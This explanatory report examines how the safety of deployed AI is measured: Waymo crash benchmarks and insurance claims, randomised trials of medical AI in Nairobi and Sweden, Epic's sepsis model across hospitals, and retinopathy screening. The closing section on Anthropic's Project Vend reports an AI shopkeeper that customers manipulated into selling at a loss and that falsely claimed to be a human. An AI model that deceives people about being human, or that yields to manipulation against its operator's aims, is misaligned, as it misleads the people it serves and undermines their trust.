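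The benchmark also has to reflect where in a city the robotaxis drive. In a hypothetical city, human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and they drive 20 per cent of their miles downtown, so their average is 2.8. For a fleet that drives 70 per cent of its miles downtown, the right benchmark is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8. If that fleet had 3 crashes per million miles, it would look slightly worse than the average human driver even though it was much safer than human drivers on the same streets.

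Waymo corrects for injury crashes that police don't record. If police record 68 of every 100 injury crashes, the true rate is the recorded rate divided by 0.68, or 47 per cent higher. The 68 per cent figure is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that under-reporting may differ between cities.

### The 841 avoided crashes

In late September 2026, Waymo announced that its cars had been in 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82 per cent, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). The figures run to June 2026 and cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo gives its own rate as 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and the benchmark as 3.77. Over 271.3 million miles, these rates imply

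- about 182 injury crashes involving Waymo cars
- about 1,023 injury crashes for average human drivers.

The 182 crashes include some that were other people's fault. Of the 182, 88 were rear-end collisions, for which the reduction from the benchmark was comparatively small (48 per cent). Much of the overall reduction came from fewer collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo cars had 15 such collisions with injuries, compared with the 404 predicted by the benchmark.

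Waymo's cars had 95 per cent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death than the benchmark for human drivers, about 3 instead of 58. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not yet driven enough miles for a meaningful comparison.

The estimate of 841 avoided crashes depends heavily on the benchmark. Without the correction for under-reporting, the benchmark would be about 2.56 crashes per million miles. The reduction would still be large, at 74 per cent, but the number of avoided crashes would drop to about 510.

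### The insurance institute's study

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, collected the crash reports that operators of driverless cars filed from July 2021 to December 2024. In *Rise of the machines*, they judged from each crash's description whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or well-known name. 736 crashes remained after they removed duplicates, crashes off public roads and crashes in which a person was driving. They judged that people would or might have reported 159 of these, including 64 that involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

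The study compared Waymo's crashes with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same urban areas, again excluding freeways. It did not adjust for crashes that human drivers had failed to report, and it counted every doubtful Waymo crash as one that people would have reported. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 per cent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. Their rate of crashes with injuries was 81 per cent lower.

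| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% | −84% to −66% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% | −58% to −4% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% | −89% to −37% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% | −87% to +274% |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% | −75% to −60% |

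The last column shows the range of true differences compatible with so few crashes. Teoh and colleagues calculated this range only for all four cities combined. The single-city ranges come from applying the standard formula for rare, independent events to their crash counts.

The Austin figure, which looks like an exception, is almost no evidence of how well Waymo's cars handle the city, because they had driven only 555,000 miles there. Waymo's rate was 3 per cent above the human rate in the paper and 4 per cent above it in IIHS's announcement, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, a difference that comes from rounding. Over the distance Waymo drove, human drivers would have had 1.9 crashes, and Waymo had 2. One crash fewer would have put Waymo 48 per cent below human drivers, and one more would have put it 55 per cent above them. By June 2026 the cars had driven 21 million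 miles in Austin, and their injury rate there was the lowest of Waymo's five cities.

### Why the cities differ

San Francisco's smaller gap is harder to dismiss because it is based on 25 crashes. Streetsblog SF (2026) suggests that the gap may reflect inconsistencies in what people report to the police. The institute's data support this explanation. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 76 per cent below the human rate in San Francisco, 77 per cent below in Los Angeles and 81 per cent below in Phoenix. San Francisco therefore seems unusual mainly in its minor crashes, although these figures are based on only 14 crashes in total.

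In the San Francisco area, 53 per cent of recorded human crashes involved an injury, compared with 43 per cent in Los Angeles, where the same state rules apply. A smaller share of minor crashes probably reaches police records in San Francisco, which would make human drivers there look safer than they are, although their crashes may actually be more severe. The official estimate of human driving in the area also jumped from 8.2 billion miles in 2023 to 10.5 billion in 2024, which lowered the human crash rate. Teoh and colleagues suspect a data error or a change in reporting.

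The choice of benchmark has an even larger effect on Waymo's own figures. The table below compares Waymo's injury crashes per million miles up to June 2026 with the human rate from Waymo's benchmark and the human rate from the institute's study.

| City | Waymo's rate | Waymo's benchmark | Difference | Institute's human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% | 1.33 | −58% |
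| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% | 1.27 | −47% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% | 1.73 | −50% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% | 1.42 | −63% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% | not studied | |
| All | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | 1.49 | −55% |

For San Francisco, the human crash rate in Waymo's benchmark is five times the institute's. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5, and geography probably explains most of the rest. The institute's area includes Oakland and other surrounding cities, while Waymo's benchmark gives most weight to the streets its cars use most, which tend to be dense and dangerous.

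The institute's human rates put Waymo at a disadvantage in this comparison because they count only injuries reported to the police, while Waymo's rate includes every alleged injury. The human rates also date from 2021 to 2024. Used as a pessimistic check, they still put Waymo's injury rate at roughly half the human rate or lower in all four cities, but they reduce the estimated number of avoided crashes from 841 to about 220.

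Differences between places can also arise by chance, apart from any *between-site variation*, which is how much the true result differs from one site to another. Waymo's injury rates range from 0.52 in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. If the true rate were the same in all five cities, chance would still produce a spread at least this wide almost one time in five. The human benchmark varies more, from 1.95 to 6.71. Most of the difference between the 65 per cent reduction in Los Angeles and the 90 per cent reduction in San Francisco therefore comes from differences in the human benchmark.

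An insurer pricing robotaxi coverage in a new city still needs to know how much to rely on records from earlier cities, which is a separate statistical problem.

### More crashes and a lower rate in Los Angeles

Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024, 219 in 2025, and 186 in 2026 by early October. The rate per million miles fell from 13.7 in 2024 to 6.7 in 2025 and then to below 6. Both the counts and the rates come from a Los Angeles Times analysis summarised in *Waymo Robotaxi* (Song, 2026).

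Waymo's cars drove 5 million miles in Los Angeles in 2024 and about 32.7 million in 2025, based on Waymo's published running totals. The number of crashes roughly tripled even though the crash rate halved, because the cars drove six and a half times as many miles.

Enrico (2026) reports in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that just over 80 per cent of this year's crashes caused no apparent injury and that the robotaxi was standing still in 82 of the 186. In one case, it had moved aside for an emergency vehicle, which then hit it. Enrico attributes the counts to a public dashboard that Berkeley researcher Matthew Raifman and his colleagues built from government data.

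The fall in the rate may exaggerate the improvement. Song gives a rate of about 57 for 2023, but this reflects only about 8 crashes, because Waymo drove just 140,000 miles in the city that year. NHTSA also stopped requiring reports of many trivial contacts in June 2025. California has its own reporting rules, so the effect on the rate depends on how the dashboard combines the two sources.

Injury crashes show a flatter trend. Waymo reported 82 per cent fewer of them than human drivers would have had, both at about 170 million miles and at 271 million, so the most recent 100 million miles were about as safe, relative to human driving, as the earlier ones. Teoh and colleagues compare their 68 per cent with earlier estimates of 64 per cent for Google's programme in 2017 and 55 per cent for Waymo in 2024, and conclude that the company is maintaining its level of safety as it expands. Doing so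 on unfamiliar streets is an achievement, but a steady advantage over human drivers is not evidence that the cars are getting safer.

### Insurance claims and types of crash

Crash reports depend on what an operator or a police officer writes down. Insurance claims are a useful check because people seeking compensation have a reason to file them. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, describes a comparison by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re. Over 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's vehicles, other people filed nine claims for property damage and two for injuries. These were 88 and 92 per cent below the rates for human-driven vehicles in the same areas, which implies that human drivers would have led to about 75 and 25 claims over the same distance.

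Waymo's modern cars could explain some of that advantage, but the reductions were still 86 and 90 per cent when the researchers compared Waymo only with recent models, which have more safety equipment. Liability claims also measure the harm Waymo caused more closely than crash counts do, since a driver who runs into a stationary robotaxi will usually struggle to claim from its owner. There were only two injury claims, however, so the true reduction in them could be nearer 70 per cent.

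*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examines what kinds of crashes driverless cars have, which can be studied without mileage data. Jang used a language model to sort operators' crash descriptions into the categories of a national sample of police-reported crashes. The comparison covers 828 crashes from 2021 to 2024, of which up to 576 involved cars with no driver on board.

Single-vehicle crashes, such as hitting a pole, made up a smaller share of all crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers, at 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share depending on which crashes Jang included. For crashes involving a turn across another vehicle's path, the figure was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share, but this result is less certain because Jang could not check the model's sorting for that category. In the more serious rear-end crashes, other vehicles hit driverless cars from behind about eight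 times as often as driverless cars hit the vehicle in front. For human drivers, the two are about equally common.

A mix of crash types cannot show how often cars crash, because an operator whose cars crashed ten times as often in every category would have the same mix. But the results fit the rates that Waymo and the institute report, since both found particularly large reductions in single-vehicle crashes.

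Jang also found a problem with the descriptions, which the operators write. The recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the language model, using the descriptions, classified only 7 of them that way. Jang therefore relied on the points of contact. The descriptions also often left out police involvement, which matters for the institute's study because Teoh and colleagues relied on the same kind of text. But even if they had missed half of the Waymo crashes that people would have reported, Waymo's rate would be 2.56 per million miles, 37 per cent below the human rate.

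### Disputes about the record

Critics object that Waymo supplies much of the evidence about itself. It writes the crash reports, publishes the mileage and builds the benchmark. Waymo replies that it uses the reports NHTSA requires, publishes each report's identifier so that others can repeat the calculation, and has had its methods peer-reviewed.

NHTSA can also act against an operator that reports crashes incompletely. In 2023 a car from Cruise, which General Motors owned, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Cruise did not report the crash fully, and NHTSA later imposed a consent order. The case shows that NHTSA enforces its reporting rule, but also that an operator can omit the most important part of a crash from its report.

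The institute is not fully independent of Waymo either. It used Waymo's mileage figures, and two of its researchers have written guidelines for such studies with Waymo staff. But the mileage would have to be implausibly wrong to change the conclusion, since Waymo's crash rate would equal the human rate only if its cars had driven about 16 million miles instead of 50 million.

Another criticism is that the average human driver is too low a benchmark, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Streetsblog SF calls the bar "way too low". Waymo answers that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Teoh and colleagues consider both comparisons legitimate and warn that a lower crash rate than humans does not by itself make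 a deployment safe. The comparison with actual drivers is mostly what a city needs when deciding whether to admit robotaxis, while a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a careful friend needs the comparison with sober, attentive drivers.

Empty cars also lower the injury rate, since they have no occupants to hurt. About half of the Waymo cars in the institute's 64 crashes were empty. In Jang's data on more serious crashes, 28 per cent of those involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66 per cent for human drivers. For driverless cars with passengers, the figure was 44 per cent, so the empty cars account for about two-fifths of the gap. Waymo points out that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which an airbag went off were also 82 per cent below the benchmark. Empty seats therefore cannot explain most of the reduction.

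The journalist David Zipper argued at a conference covered by Streetsblog NYC (2026) that robotaxis could lead to more crashes even if each mile is safer, because they may tempt people to take extra trips or give up public transport. Waymo replies that it would have to increase overall driving by more than 80 per cent to cause a net increase in crashes. That test is wrong because the net effect depends on how much human driving the robotaxis replace. At Waymo's rates, 100 million robotaxi miles result in about 67 injury crashes, as many as 18 million miles of human driving. Injuries should fall if those robotaxi miles replace more than 18 million human-driven miles and rise if they replace fewer. With the institute's human rate, the threshold is 45 million. Many robotaxi miles carry no passenger and replace no human driving, and Waymo's safety data do not show how passengers would otherwise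 have travelled.

Some safety advocates call Waymo's data incomplete, according to Hawkins, who covers transport for The Verge. Crash statistics miss harm that involves no collision, such as the delay a stopped robotaxi could cause an ambulance. Waymo's comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, such as when a robotaxi stops suddenly and two vehicles behind it hit each other.

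Waymo leaves such crashes out because police records don't list vehicles that nobody touched, so including them would count against robotaxis and not against people. Leaving them out makes the comparison consistent, but it hides a real difference if robotaxis stop unexpectedly more often than people do, which they may well. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examines 78 of Waymo's more serious crashes and reports that many involved bad mistakes by other drivers. It also reports that when a Waymo made a mistake, it was almost always being too cautious, as when one stopped on a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge. Excessive caution is likely to block roads and confuse drivers more often than it causes direct collisions.

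### Other operators and other kinds of AI

Waymo's cars have had substantially fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on ordinary streets in five American cities with little snow. Two different benchmarks and a set of insurance claims all show a reduction, though its size could be anywhere from about half to more than four-fifths. Raifman, whose dashboard supplied the Los Angeles figures, told reporters that driverless cars are probably safer than human drivers where they currently operate, but that this result does not carry over to all driving conditions.

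These findings may not apply to Waymo's competitors. The institute calculated no rate for them because they publish little or no mileage. Cruise cars had 41 driverless crashes that people would or might have reported, 32 of them in San Francisco, where Waymo had 25 such crashes. Without Cruise's mileage, nobody can tell whether its cars were more dangerous or simply drove more. Jang's paper includes every operator, but Waymo accounts for 79 per cent of the driverless crashes in it. The technology also differs, since Waymo and Amazon's Zoox use lidar, which measures distances with lasers, and Tesla does not. Song reports that experts do not yet have enough data to say which approach is safer.

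Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety offices, wants people to judge the technology "by consistent data collected over millions of miles" rather than by a single viral video, according to Smart Cities Dive. That standard is fair for Waymo, but Tesla had driven only 380,000 miles without supervision when the institute published its study in July 2026, Electrek reports. At the human rate of 4.06 crashes per million miles, about 1.5 crashes would be expected over that distance. For an operator that small, a careful investigation of each crash is more informative than the rate.

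Robotaxis are even weaker evidence about AI that does not drive. A car that brakes well for a cyclist doesn't show whether a chatbot will discourage a teenager from suicide. The methods used to measure robotaxi safety are also hard to apply to other AI. A collision happens at a known time and leaves visible damage, while a patient may never learn that a chatbot's advice was bad. Human drivers have a measured crash rate, but nobody has measured how often friends or relatives give bad advice in the kinds of conversations people now have with chatbots. A comparison like Waymo's is more feasible where AI takes over work that professionals already do and record, such as reading hospital scans.

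## Medical AI in one hospital and in many

To compare robotaxis with human drivers, researchers have to search public records. Medical researchers can often create their own comparison group by choosing at random which clinicians or patients get the AI. Some have also tested one product at many hospitals, which shows how well a result from one hospital holds at others.

### The Nairobi clinics

AI Consult checks clinicians' work in Penda Health's clinics. It reads the electronic record as the clinician fills it in and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a warning that the clinician has to acknowledge but can then ignore. The tool ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Its users were clinical officers, who provide most of Kenya's primary care after three years of training and a supervised internship.

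From 30 January to 18 April 2025, a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics had the tool. Korom and colleagues compared 20,589 visits to the 57 clinicians who had it with 18,990 visits to the 49 who did not. A panel of 108 doctors graded the notes from a random sample of visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. From March onwards, clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it. The published figures imply that treatment errors occurred in about 49 per cent of visits with the tool and about 57 per cent of visits without it.

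The tool had much less effect in its first month. At the start, about 35 to 40 per cent of visits in both groups ended with a red warning unresolved. For the comparison group, the software logged the warnings without showing them. Penda's staff watched clinicians at work and found that the warnings often arrived too late to be useful, so engineers cut the average wait to under three seconds. In March, Penda began a campaign to get clinicians to act on the warnings. Respected colleagues at each clinic coached the others, and managers told clinicians how their rates of unresolved warnings compared with their peers'. Penda also persuaded clinicians who wrote up their notes after the visit to type them during it, while they could still change the treatment. The share of visits with an unresolved warning fell to 20 per cent among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40 per cent among the rest.

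Korom and colleagues credit this work with making the tool effective, and note that treatment errors fell by only 4 per cent in the first month. The difference between the two periods is limited evidence for this, because a gap that large would arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time, and by March the clinicians also had a faster tool and a month of practice. The drop in unresolved warnings is better evidence that something in the rollout worked, because the comparison group's rate did not change, but it does not show how much of the drop came from the coaching and how much from the faster software.

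The graders also saw only the notes. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes (about 600 characters, compared with 490, by the end), and a fuller note can make the same care look better. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. When Penda called patients eight days later, 3.8 per cent of the AI group and 4.3 per cent of the other group said they were not feeling better. That difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60 per cent of patients did not respond.

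A second randomised trial at Penda focused on patients' health. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) assigned 52 clinical officers at 16 clinics to use the tool and 51 to work without it, from April to July 2025. Research assistants phoned patients after 3 and 14 days. Kenyan family physicians, who did not know which group a patient was in, then decided whether the treatment had failed, for example because the patient had returned with the same symptoms or needed emergency care.

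Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the group with the AI tool (2.2 per cent) and 94 of 4,654 in the group without it (2.0 per cent). After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool, with a 95 per cent range from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result. It was justified because the two groups had very different mixes of clinics. At the Kawangware clinic, 329 patients saw an officer with the tool and 24 saw one without it, while at the Pipeline clinic the numbers were 90 and 585. However, the benefit appears only after adjustment and could still be due to chance, so it is not reliable.

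The trial was designed on the assumption that the tool would halve the failure rate, so it could have detected only a large effect. In the first study, graders found treatment errors in about half of all visits, yet in the trial treatment failed within two weeks for only about 1 patient in 50. Most patients evidently recover despite the errors, so preventing an eighth of the errors would hardly change the failure rate. Detecting a modest effect on hospital admissions and deaths would have required more than 100,000 patients.

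The comparison group may also have benefited from the tool. The trial began four days after the first study ended, so some of the officers working without AI Consult had probably just used it for eleven weeks. Korom and colleagues had found that clinicians learned to avoid triggering red warnings. Any skill the officers kept would make the two groups more alike.

Reviewers linked none of the trial's 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, to the tool, though Agweyu and colleagues warn that the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. The physicians also examined 1,000 outputs that had triggered red warnings. They rated 92 per cent of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4 per cent at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 195 of the 1,000 cases. Today's models would presumably give better advice than GPT-4o, but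 in Nairobi the bigger problem was that clinicians didn't act on good advice. This time nobody offered them extra incentives to use the tool, so the trial's results are probably closer to what another network would get if it only switched the tool on.

### Breast screening in Sweden

Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden's screening programme. In the MASAI trial, as Lund University describes it, software marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each scan a risk score that determined whether one or two of them read it. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this software-supported reading or to ordinary double reading.

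*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's latest results, on interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. A higher rate in the AI group would suggest that the software was missing tumours. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026).

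ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents this as a 12 per cent reduction in later diagnoses. With about 53,000 women in each group, the rates correspond to roughly 82 cancers and 93, and chance could easily produce a difference of 11. The true effect could be anything from about a third fewer interval cancers to almost a fifth more.

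The trial tested a more modest claim, non-inferiority, which means that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin the researchers fixed in advance. AI-supported screening met this standard. That may be enough for a health service short of radiologists, which would benefit from the reduced workload even if it found no extra cancers. It would probably find some, since AI-supported screening caught a significantly larger share of cancers than double reading, which caught 73.8 per cent. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of women without cancer, according to epocrates.

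This is much stronger evidence than the Nairobi trial produced. Interval cancers matter directly to patients, and MASAI had about eleven times as many participants. But at least one radiologist still read every scan, so the result does not support letting software read mammograms alone. MASAI also compared the software-supported readings with readings by two radiologists. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each scan, so the software would save less work, and a hospital there would need a different trial to learn whether it improved on current practice.

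### One sepsis model in many hospitals

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the patient's organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records to many American hospitals, released a model that repeatedly scored each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model before anyone outside Epic had published a large test of it.

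*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the scores of Epic's sepsis model with outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The paper measured the AUROC, which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random guessing would achieve 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites, but the model achieved 0.63 in Michigan. At one alert setting, it caught only a third of the sepsis cases, and 12 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

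Part of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis. Epic had defined it using billing codes. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers called those codes imprecise but accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong. The model also used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis. Doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection, so an alert based on that order may give them no new information.

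Later tests at other hospitals gave similar results, which suggests that the Michigan result was not a fluke. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined 11 external validation results covering more than 900,000 patients and found an average AUROC of 0.65. The Michigan study was therefore a better guide to the model's performance at other hospitals than the vendor's results from three sites.

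But no average describes this model's performance well. Nine of the 11 results came from hospitals in a single network, and they ranged from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72. Patel and colleagues give a 95 per cent range of 0.61 to 0.70 for the average, but 5 of the 11 results lie outside it. That range covers uncertainty about the average and does not predict the result at any one hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites outside tests with results from 0.47 to 0.83.

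The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Sepsis may be hard to tell apart from other problems in very sick patients.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Each hospital trains it on its own past patients, and it predicts sepsis as defined by standard clinical criteria instead of billing codes. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems.

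| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The old version kept running in the background, so the researchers could compare both on the same patients. The new version was a real improvement at all four health systems, and its lowest AUROC was close to the old version's highest (0.84).

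Some of the gain may be less useful than it looks. The researchers tested the model against the definition of sepsis it had been trained to predict, but the first version had not been trained to predict that definition. That definition also requires a doctor to have ordered cultures and antibiotics, so an alert could prompt the orders that later made the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed in line with earlier years, which suggests this effect was small.

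A hospital still cannot rely on another's good results to decide how to set up the model. Emory could catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases by alerting staff at a score of 37, but Michigan had to alert them at 14 to catch the same share. A hospital like Michigan that copied Emory's setting would probably miss many patients. The model had its best AUROC at MetroHealth, but a smaller share of flagged patients developed sepsis there than in Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. A hospital worried about missed cases and one worried about false alarms could reasonably disagree about where the model worked best.

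False alarms are still a problem at every site. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts, depending on the site, to find one case of sepsis beginning within the next 12 hours. The study was not designed to show whether the alerts save lives. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

### Eye screening in Thailand and India

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, but treatment can prevent blindness if the damage is found in time. At Thai clinics, nurses photographed patients' eyes and emailed the images to a specialist, who often took one to two weeks to reply. Google built a system that could assess a photograph immediately. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues watched the system in use and interviewed nurses across 11 clinics. They had no comparison group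 because they wanted to learn how the system fitted into a clinic's day.

The system rejected more than a fifth of the photographs as too poor to judge, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). The software was trained on high-quality scans, but the nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light. Patients with rejected photographs had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. Nurses also had to upload the photographs over slow internet connections. One nurse said patients had been waiting since six in the morning and only ten had been screened in the first two hours.

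Google's team measured the system's accuracy in Thailand around the same time. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine clinics, where retina specialists also reviewed every image as a safeguard. The system caught 91.4 per cent of sight-threatening cases, and the specialists caught 84.8 per cent. Both correctly cleared about 95 per cent of the other patients.

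The system could match specialists at reading photographs and still waste patients' time. A hospital manager who had seen only the accuracy study would have had little reason to check the lighting or the internet connection. If the field study had been the only evidence, the manager might have rejected a system that found more disease than the specialists did.

Google now licenses the model to partners in India and Thailand. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) checked the model's results for a random sample of 4,537 of the more than 600,000 patients it had screened in India. The model caught 97.0 per cent of severe cases and correctly ruled out severe disease in 96.4 per cent of the other patients. It graded the severe cases it missed as moderate disease. Google employees took part in the study, but random sampling at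 least prevented anyone from picking the clinics with the best results.

### What each design can establish

Only the randomised trials give good grounds for saying that the AI caused a difference. Clinicians were assigned AI Consult at random, so the tool is the most likely explanation for their better notes. However, randomisation does not explain why a tool worked or make the trial sites typical. In the second Nairobi trial, the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool. This is modest evidence of consistency, because the statistical method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average. The clinics also share managers, software and training, so their agreement is weak evidence of how the tool would perform in a hospital outside the network.

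A before-and-after study compares a site with its own past. It is cheaper and often the only option once everyone has the tool, but other changes at the site can affect the result. Before Penda used language models, it installed rule-based software that reminded clinicians of national guidelines. Within a year, adherence rose from a national baseline of 40 per cent to over 90 per cent. But Penda was running other quality programmes at the same time, and nobody can say how much of the rise came from the software.

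A comparison group can resolve this kind of doubt. During the first AI Consult study, the share of visits in which the tool's first check produced a red warning fell from 45 to 35 per cent among clinicians who had the tool. A change of season or an easier mix of patients could have caused that fall. But the share stayed between 45 and 50 per cent among clinicians without the tool, so the first group had probably learned from the warnings. Without a comparison group, a before-and-after comparison is convincing only when the change is large and sudden and nothing else happened at the time, as when engineers rewrite a program and its response time drops at once.

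Descriptive studies are best at finding problems that nobody thought to measure. A trial would have counted patients waiting on a slow connection only if its designers already suspected the problem. Korom and colleagues found a similar problem in their review of 12 patient safety reports. An infant with a fever and low oxygen had died after the tool produced several red warnings that recommended oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. The warnings did not appear reliably in those early weeks, so it is unclear whether the clinician saw them. This case alone is enough reason to check at every new site that warnings appear on the screen.

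A single case can also reveal a benefit. Michigan Public (2026) describes how Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, heard a possible heart defect in a child through her stethoscope. A specialist later confirmed it. Njeri says that without AI Consult she would have sent the child home. Her account makes it plausible that the tool sometimes prevents serious harm, a benefit that two weeks of follow-up might not detect. It cannot show how often this happens, or whether the tool distracts other clinicians from equally serious problems.

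### Do only well-run sites take part?

One reasonable objection to generalising from these results is that badly run hospitals rarely volunteer for research. Penda had used electronic records since 2017, and its managers could monitor more than 8,000 of the tool's responses a day. Korom and colleagues call it a particularly strong setting for digital health. A clinic that installed the same software without coaching might get results closer to the weak ones of the first month.

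But good management can also make a tool look less useful. Agweyu and colleagues argue that Penda's regular audits and feedback left less room for improvement, so the tool might help more at a weaker clinic. In a University of Birmingham statement, the trial team raised the same issue for richer countries, where standards of care are already high. The two effects of good management work in opposite directions, and a trial in one network cannot show which is larger.

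The sepsis studies include different kinds of hospital, and the model's accuracy seems to have depended more on the type of patient than on the hospital's reputation. The new version had its lowest AUROCs at Michigan and Oregon, large academic centres that take complex cases, and its highest at MetroHealth, which serves many patients who cannot afford care elsewhere. Testing the model only at leading academic hospitals would have underestimated its accuracy at many others.

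The objection is harder to answer for safety. In the Nairobi trial, about 4 per cent of the advice that physicians reviewed was at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, though a clinician had the chance to reject it. A clinic with exhausted staff and no audits might catch fewer of these errors and would be less likely to notice or report the harm. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly install sepsis tools without testing them locally, so the sites with the least evidence may include those with the most problems.

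Researchers can reduce this bias by choosing sites from a vendor's full list of customers instead of waiting for volunteers, and by reporting which refused. The Indian study partly reduced it by sampling patients after the system was already in wide use. A similar sample of AI Consult's advice, from every clinic that had bought it, would cost far less than another trial. It would show how often the advice was bad at sites that would never have volunteered, but not what happened to the patients.

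## Single deployments and single failures of AI agents

Few researchers have run trials like those in Nairobi or Sweden on AI agents. An agent's developer may replace the underlying model before a trial is over. Most evidence about agents therefore comes from narrative accounts by the people who deployed them and from investigations of failures.

### A shop run by a language model

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop that a Claude model ran for about a month in the company's San Francisco office. Anthropic worked with Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company. The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for self-checkout. In *Project Vend*, the software developer Willison quotes the model's instructions, which told it to make a profit by stocking popular products and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The model could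 search the web, keep notes, set prices and exchange messages with customers.

The shopkeeper, which Anthropic nicknamed Claudius, lost money. Employees talked it into selling goods, especially tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. At one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded it would not hire Claudius but saw ways to improve it.

In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the shopkeeper got newer models and more tools, including software to keep track of customers. The project also added a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London. Weekly losses became rare. But people could still manipulate the shopkeeper, and it still ran into legal problems, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*.

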